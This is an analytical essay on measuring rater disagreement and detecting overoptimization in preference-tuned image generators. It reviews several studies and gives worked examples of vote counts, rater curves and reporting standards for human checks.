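In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of disability organisations rated how well generated images portrayed their communities. One rated some of the images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54), and most changes were of a single point on a five-point scale. The researchers looked at examples and concluded that the rater had become more or less sensitive to certain errors, not that the images were ambiguous. Splitting the variance into stable taste and noise would count these changes as noise, although the rater may really have changed their mind.

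In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people each judged three items twice and gave the same answer both times in eight of the nine cases. With so few repeats, the true rate at which people repeat their answers could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

A study of text gives weaker evidence that preferences are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where their first preference had been slight. If image raters are equally changeable, they could reverse many of the near-ties in a dataset such as PAM∃LA on a second viewing.

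Knowing whether disagreement is stable taste or noise would change how to interpret the agreement rates from earlier studies. When generators are of similar quality, raters agree on about 65% of pairs, which the bell-curve formula converts to a correlation of 0.45 between two people. The same formula converts the share of choices a person repeats into a correlation between that person's first and second judgements. The beholder index is 1 minus the ratio of the between-person correlation to the within-person correlation.

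| Share of their own choices that raters repeat | Implied beholder index |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0 |
| 68%, as with the chatbot replies | 0.15 |
| 76%, as Leder's ratings of paintings imply | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.52 |

The 65% agreement rate is consistent with both rows. In the top row, all the disagreement is noise and people share one standard. In the bottom row, slightly more than half of stable taste is private.

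A small study could test whether disagreement is stable taste or noise. Fifty people rating 100 images twice would produce 10,000 ratings, about a seventh of the number in PAM∃LA. The sessions should be at least a week apart, so that people don't remember their answers, but close enough that their tastes don't change. The raters shouldn't have been screened for agreement, and the images should include several from each prompt, made before and after tuning.

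The number of images each person rates also matters. In Higashi's dataset of 5,500 faces, seven people rated every face twice. The part of a rating that was specific to the person and the face correlated at only 0.12 between the two occasions, so that part of any single rating was mostly noise. Yet over thousands of faces, the pattern of who shared similar tastes was almost perfectly repeatable (0.975). Low repeatability on a few images therefore doesn't rule out stable taste.

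Raters should score beauty, artifacts and prompt fidelity separately, which would also test whether people share a standard for faults but not for taste. If they do, the index should be low for artifacts and fidelity and much higher for beauty. If the index were also high for artifacts, people would differ consistently in which flaws they notice or mind, and even counts of malformed hands would vary from rater to rater.

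## Whether raters who disagree can still detect overoptimization

People who like different images may still agree that tuning has made a generator worse. A panel's verdict can therefore be useful even if no one has yet measured how much of the raters' disagreement is taste rather than noise. Its usefulness depends on how differently the raters respond to tuning and on what kind of damage the tuning does.

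### Two raters with different turning points

Gao and colleagues' formula for the gain in gold score, R(d) = d(a − b·d), is based on a single gold standard, but it can also describe one person's ratings. As a made-up example, suppose rater X has a = 1 and b = 0.1, and rater Y has a = 0.6 and b = 0.15. Y might like muted colours, so tuning pleases Y less at first and does harm sooner.

| Amount of tuning (d) | X's gain | Y's gain | Average gain |
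|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 3.2 | 2.18 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.50 | −0.75 | 0.88 |
| 6.4 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −9.00 | −4.50 |

X's gain grows until d = 5, and after d = 10 X prefers the untuned generator. For Y, these points are d = 2 and d = 4. Between 2 and 5, the raters disagree about whether to stop tuning. After 5, both think further tuning makes the images worse, and after 10, both prefer the untuned generator. Their average gain peaks at d = 3.2 and falls to zero at d = 6.4, where X's gain of 2.3 points cancels Y's equal loss.

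How soon both raters object also depends on what they compare. They both object from d = 5 onwards if they compare each checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator from one stage of tuning) with the one before it, but not until d = 10 if they only compare tuned images with untuned ones. Many human checks use only the comparison with untuned images, which is slower to reveal damage that everyone can see.

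In the range where X and Y disagree, a vote can make it look as if nothing has changed. If we treat the gains as Bradley-Terry scores, X picks an image from d = 4 over one from d = 3 57% of the time, and Y does so 39% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of both kinds of rater therefore picks the d = 4 image 48% of the time. When the raters compare images from d = 5 and d = 8, both kinds prefer the earlier image. X picks the d = 8 image 29% of the time, Y 2%, and the panel 15%.

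A majority can also push tuning past the point that is best on average. Suppose 60% of the panel are like X, and everyone always votes for the image they like better. The panel then votes for more tuning until d = 5, although its average gain peaks at d = 3.5. By then, the other 40% already prefer the untuned generator.

### Obvious damage and changes of style

The clearest cases of overoptimization resemble the range beyond d = 5. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to tune the generator FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2 as the proxy reward. The reward kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. When they used the reward model UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

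The team blames the way this kind of training compares images. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image's influence on training depends on

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images score 3.49, 3.50, 3.50 and 3.51, the formula gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. It gives the same values for scores of 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A difference of a hundredth of a point therefore steers the generator as strongly as a difference of a full point, even though people might well split evenly over which of two images so close in score is better.

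This explanation may be incomplete. The team found that images drifted toward darkness much less when training used the share of the group that each image outscored on UnifiedReward, instead of its raw score. But that share also ignores how small the gaps between scores are, so something else about raw scores probably contributes to the problem.

Reward models held out of tuning didn't detect the damage. The generator tuned on HPSv2 scored higher than the untuned one on PickScore (22.62 against 22.42), ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27) and an aesthetic score (6.20 against 6.13). The scored version may predate the collapse, but the team describes its images as oversaturated too. In this case, looking at the images was a better test for overoptimization than scoring them with other reward models.

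The team's checklist benchmark did detect a decline. It breaks each of 600 prompts into one to five specific requirements, and a language model checks whether the images meet them. Tuning on HPSv2 lowered the overall score from 61.3% to 58.8%, and the score for showing the requested style from 83.9% to 75.2%. To test the language model, five people also checked 400 of these requirements. They agreed with one another 92% of the time overall and 96% on style.

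So a change of style can be a fault that raters agree on, provided the prompt names a style.

Liu and colleagues report that after 780 steps of tuning on their own reward model, the generator tended towards anime or illustration whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism. It also added people the prompt hadn't asked for. The team counts both as reward hacking, but someone who likes anime might prefer the images from step 780 to all the earlier ones. The added people are harder to classify because a street with a woman in it still matches "a street at dusk", and whether she spoils the picture depends on what the prompt author wanted it for.

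Liu's team used PickScore as its gold standard, and PickScore's scores levelled off or fell late in tuning. This suggests that the late changes would displease people like the prompt writers whose preferences PickScore was trained on. Ratings from a group of anime fans could have levelled off or fallen later.

Malformed objects leave less room for such doubts. Hong and colleagues tuned another generator, Janus-Pro, on several different rewards and found structural artifacts with each, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Few people would want these unless they had asked for something surreal.

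Even removing artifacts can involve a trade-off. When Hong's team added a penalty for artifacts to the HPS reward, a language model's realism rating of the images rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The team expected this, because the penalty also discouraged exaggerated colour. Raters who all object to the bent racket could still disagree about whether the corrected generator is better overall.

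### A test without raters

Rater disagreement would matter less if developers could define overoptimization without consulting anyone. Han and colleagues come close to such a definition. They argue that tuning should make a generator produce preferred images more often, but only from the range of images it could already produce. They call leaving that range "manifold drift" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

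Their simplest demonstration uses points on a curved surface, with two hills as the preferred regions. They first trained a small model to generate points on the surface, then tuned it towards the hills. When they used a standard method with weak constraints, 92% of the points had the horizontal position of a hill, but none were still on the surface. With their own method, about 93% were in the preferred regions, and 92% of all points stayed on the surface.

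The test is much harder to apply to real images, because nobody has an equation for the surface. It would also miss most changes of style. An untuned generator can already draw anime, so after tuning, every image could be anime and still fall within the original range. The team points out that people easily notice the drift when the reward only measures legible text, but hardly notice it when the reward resembles PickScore, because the images still look good. Leaving the range isn't always harmful, and the team concedes that a weak generator may have to leave it to improve. The test is best suited to malformed images, which raters mostly agree on anyway.

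### Human choices at two stages of tuning

To find out when people start to object, researchers have to show them images from more than one stage of tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *GDRO* with a generator tuned to write legible text in its pictures. The proxy reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read that text. An existing method, Flow-GRPO, raised the reward by making the lettering so large that it crowded out the rest of the image.

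The team showed 21 people 20 sets of four images. Each set had one image from untuned FLUX.1-dev, one each from an earlier and a later stage of Flow-GRPO, and one from GDRO, the team's own method. The raters picked the best image for text accuracy, prompt fidelity and general quality, making 420 choices per question, and could declare a tie among the tuned versions.

| Version (text-recognition reward) | Text accuracy | Prompt fidelity | Quality |
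|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie among tuned versions | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Whether the earlier Flow-GRPO version was already overoptimized depends on how much someone values legible text. It rendered text more accurately than the untuned generator, but raters chose its images less often for quality. That version might suit someone making a shop sign but not someone making a landscape with a small signpost.

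The later version won 10 more of the 420 choices on text accuracy than the earlier one, a difference that could easily be chance. It won 31 fewer on prompt fidelity and 41 fewer on quality. Raters who weigh the three criteria differently could still agree that the tuning between the two versions was a mistake.

These percentages aren't win rates in direct comparisons, so the two Flow-GRPO versions, which probably looked alike, may have taken votes from each other. The votes are also pooled across raters. The later version's 34 wins on quality could be one or two from each of the 21 people, or 17 each from two people who love bold lettering. In the second case, those two people's turning points would come later than everyone else's.

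The team also built an automated score to show where the harm begins. It combines the text reward r with u, the average of three UnifiedReward ratings:

corrected score = r(u − 3) + 0.2

The score rises from 0.449 for the untuned generator to 0.548 for the earlier Flow-GRPO version, then falls to 0.481 for the later one, which suggests that tuning went too far between the two. But the 3 in the formula is a choice about how much quality should count. Wang and colleagues subtract 3 because u mostly falls between 3 and 4. Subtracting 2 would give the earlier version 1.42 and the later one 1.44, and the decline would disappear. They had human choices that supported their version of the formula, but without those choices, the score alone would not show which version of the generator was better.

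### Images optimized for particular viewers

Overoptimization and differences in taste can also appear in the same experiment, so their sizes can be compared. Maerten and colleagues optimized images for six of the people whose ratings had trained their personalized predictor. They changed only the prompts, not the generator's weights. For each of 18 prompts, a language model wrote 20 variations, FLUX.2-dev turned them into images, and a scoring model picked the best. The winning prompt then guided the next set of variations, for up to five rounds.

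The team repeated the search with the personalized predictor set to each of the six users, with HPSv3, and with Q-Align, a general model of image quality. Participants then picked the image they preferred from pairs made from the same original prompt. They made 7,650 comparisons, which the team counts as 15,300 ratings.

Images optimized for the viewer scored 1065, those optimized for another user 1038, and unoptimized images 1016. Images optimized with HPSv3 scored 959 and those optimized with Q-Align 922. The team calls this an Elo scale but doesn't give its constant. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, the win rate for a given gap is

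p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The last column of the table gives the number of votes that a new study would need to detect each win rate.

| Comparison | Gap | Win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own taste over unoptimized | 49 | 57% | 400 |
| Viewer's own taste over another user's | 27 | 54% | 1,300 |
| Another user's taste over unoptimized | 22 | 53% | 2,000 |
| Unoptimized over HPSv3 | 57 | 58% | 290 |
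| Unoptimized over Q-Align | 94 | 63% | 110 |

Optimizing for either general scoring model made the images worse, even though the search tried at most 100 prompt variations and left the generator unchanged. The damage was larger than the effect of personal taste. Viewers preferred the unoptimized image to the one optimized for Q-Align 63% of the time, but preferred an image made for them to one made for someone else only 54% of the time. Viewers whose taste wasn't targeted still got nearly half of the gain from personalized optimization (22 of 49 points).

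Differences in taste therefore didn't stop this group from detecting overoptimization. But Maerten and colleagues report the result as an average, not for each viewer, so five of the six could have disliked HPSv3's images while the sixth loved them. The experiment also tests taste more than intent, because the participants judged images from prompts the researchers supplied.

### How many votes a check needs

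The numbers of votes in the table come from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The numerator is always close to 2 for the win rates in the table, so the number of votes needed depends mainly on how far the win rate is from 50%. Halving that distance requires four times as many votes. Obvious damage takes few votes to detect, while a style change that most people barely mind can take thousands.

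Han and colleagues compared their method with others on 30 prompts. If each prompt gives one verdict and none are ties, a study of that size can reliably detect only win rates of about 75% or more. It would detect a generator that ruins most of its images, but it would usually miss damage as large as Q-Align's.

The formula also assumes independent votes, but votes from the same person aren't independent. Suppose half of all people pick the tuned image 64% of the time and the other half 44%, for an average of 54%. If 13 people cast 100 votes each, the study has the 1,300 votes the formula requires, but it could easily have drawn nine people from one half and four from the other. Its votes therefore estimate the average across all people only about as precisely as 260 independent votes would. Adding people improves the estimate much more than adding votes from the same people.

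If only the six target users compared the personalized images, each made 1,275 comparisons. That is plenty to describe those six people's preferences, but it doesn't show how often other people would prefer images personalized for their own tastes.

### Who judges that tuning went too far

In the papers discussed here, the people who first identify the damage are often the researchers themselves.

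| Study | Who judged the images | Amount of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*) | The researchers, for the oversaturated and dark images | Selected examples |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers, with PickScore as the gold standard | Selected examples |
| Hong and colleagues | The researchers, plus artifact labels from "human judgment" | Selected examples and 202 labelled pairs |
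| Han and colleagues | A human comparison of text accuracy and visual quality | 30 prompts |
| Wang and colleagues (*GDRO*) | 21 people | 420 choices per question |
| Maerten and colleagues | Users of a rating platform, with images made for six of them | 7,650 comparisons |

Researchers are well placed to notice a collapse, because they look at more of their generator's images than anyone else. But they also know which images came late in tuning, expect those to be worse, and usually have a remedy to propose, all of which could bias their judgment. This matters less for obvious failures, such as a person with a bear's head, than for complaints that images are too dark or look too much like anime. A simple precaution is to shuffle images from all the checkpoints, hide the step numbers, and ask people outside the team which images they prefer.

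Even when researchers recruit a panel, they often don't ask it about overoptimization. Han's team asked whether images from the new method were better than images from older ones. The answer helps a developer choose a method but doesn't show when tuning with either should have stopped. To find that point, raters have to compare several checkpoints from the same run.

To test whether Pref-GRPO could cope with imperfect ratings, its developers flipped 10% of the preferences at random, which they describe as roughly the usual rate of human disagreement. The benchmark score fell only from 69.5% to 67.9%. But the test simulated less disagreement than raters show when they compare generators of similar quality. Those raters agree on about 65% of pairs, whereas two raters who each departed from a shared answer at random 10% of the time would agree on 82%.

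### What a human check has to report

Suppose 100 people each compare 20 pairs of images, and each pair has one image from an earlier checkpoint and one from a later checkpoint. The later checkpoint wins 1,000 of the 2,000 votes, and the developer concludes that the extra tuning made no difference.

Suppose 100 people each compare 20 pairs of images, and overall they pick the later image half the time. They could all be choosing more or less at random, in which case about 96 of them would pick the later image between 6 and 14 times. But the same total also arises if 50 people pick the later image 18 times and the other 50 pick it twice. The generator has then become much better for half of the users and much worse for the other half. A chart of how often each person picked the later image would distinguish the two cases.

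It would also reveal milder splits. If half of the people pick the later image 60% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, the overall rate is still 50%. But the number of times each person picks the later image then has a variance of about 8.8, compared with 5 under random choice, and 100 people are enough to detect the difference.

If raters are sorted into fans and critics of the later checkpoint, and the same votes are used to calculate each group's win rate, the groups will appear to disagree even if everyone voted at random. If 100 people toss coins over 20 pairs, those who mostly pick the later image will pick it 61% of the time on average, and those who mostly pick the earlier image will pick the later one 39% of the time. The developer should use half of each person's votes to form the groups and the other half to measure the difference, or form the groups from something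 known in advance, such as age or profession.

For others to interpret a human check, its report needs at least the following:

- The population the raters came from, how the developer recruited them, and whether it screened them for agreement. A screened panel may have lost the people with the earliest turning points.
- Whether the raters wrote the prompts. If they didn't, their votes say little about whether an unrequested person spoils the image.
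- The exact question and the instructions. In the *GDRO* study, the untuned generator came last on text accuracy and almost tied for first on quality.
- The number of ties and what happened to them. If the *GDRO* team had dropped ties on text accuracy, only 73 of 420 choices would have remained, and the most heavily tuned version would have led with 36% of them.
- The distribution of votes, both across people and across pairs. An even total could also mean that the later checkpoint is better for portraits and worse for landscapes.
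- Results for each group that the developer expects to serve, with enough people in each group to support them.

With votes recorded by person, a developer could estimate a separate curve for each rater. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart can reduce the number of votes needed. In the example of X and Y, X picks d = 4 over d = 3 only 57% of the time, and it would take about 350 of X's votes to detect that preference. X picks d = 5 over d = 2 in 71% of comparisons, which would take about 40 votes to detect. Y picks d = 5 over d = 2 only 21% of the time, which would take about 20 of Y's votes.

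Two comparisons are enough to solve for a rater's a and b. If the checkpoint at d = 2 beats the untuned generator by 1.6 points in X's votes, and the checkpoint at d = 5 beats the one at d = 2 by 0.9, then a = 1 and b = 0.1. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to language models, so the developer should use a third comparison to check that it also fits people's judgements of images. Every checkpoint should generate images from the same prompts and starting noise, so that the images differ only in the amount of tuning.

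These curves would be useful even if the raters never agreed on a stopping point, because a developer can keep more than one checkpoint. Stopping at d = 3.2 for everyone gives X and Y an average gain of 1.28. Giving X the checkpoint from d = 5 and Y the one from d = 2 raises the average to 1.55, and neither gets a generator tuned past their peak.
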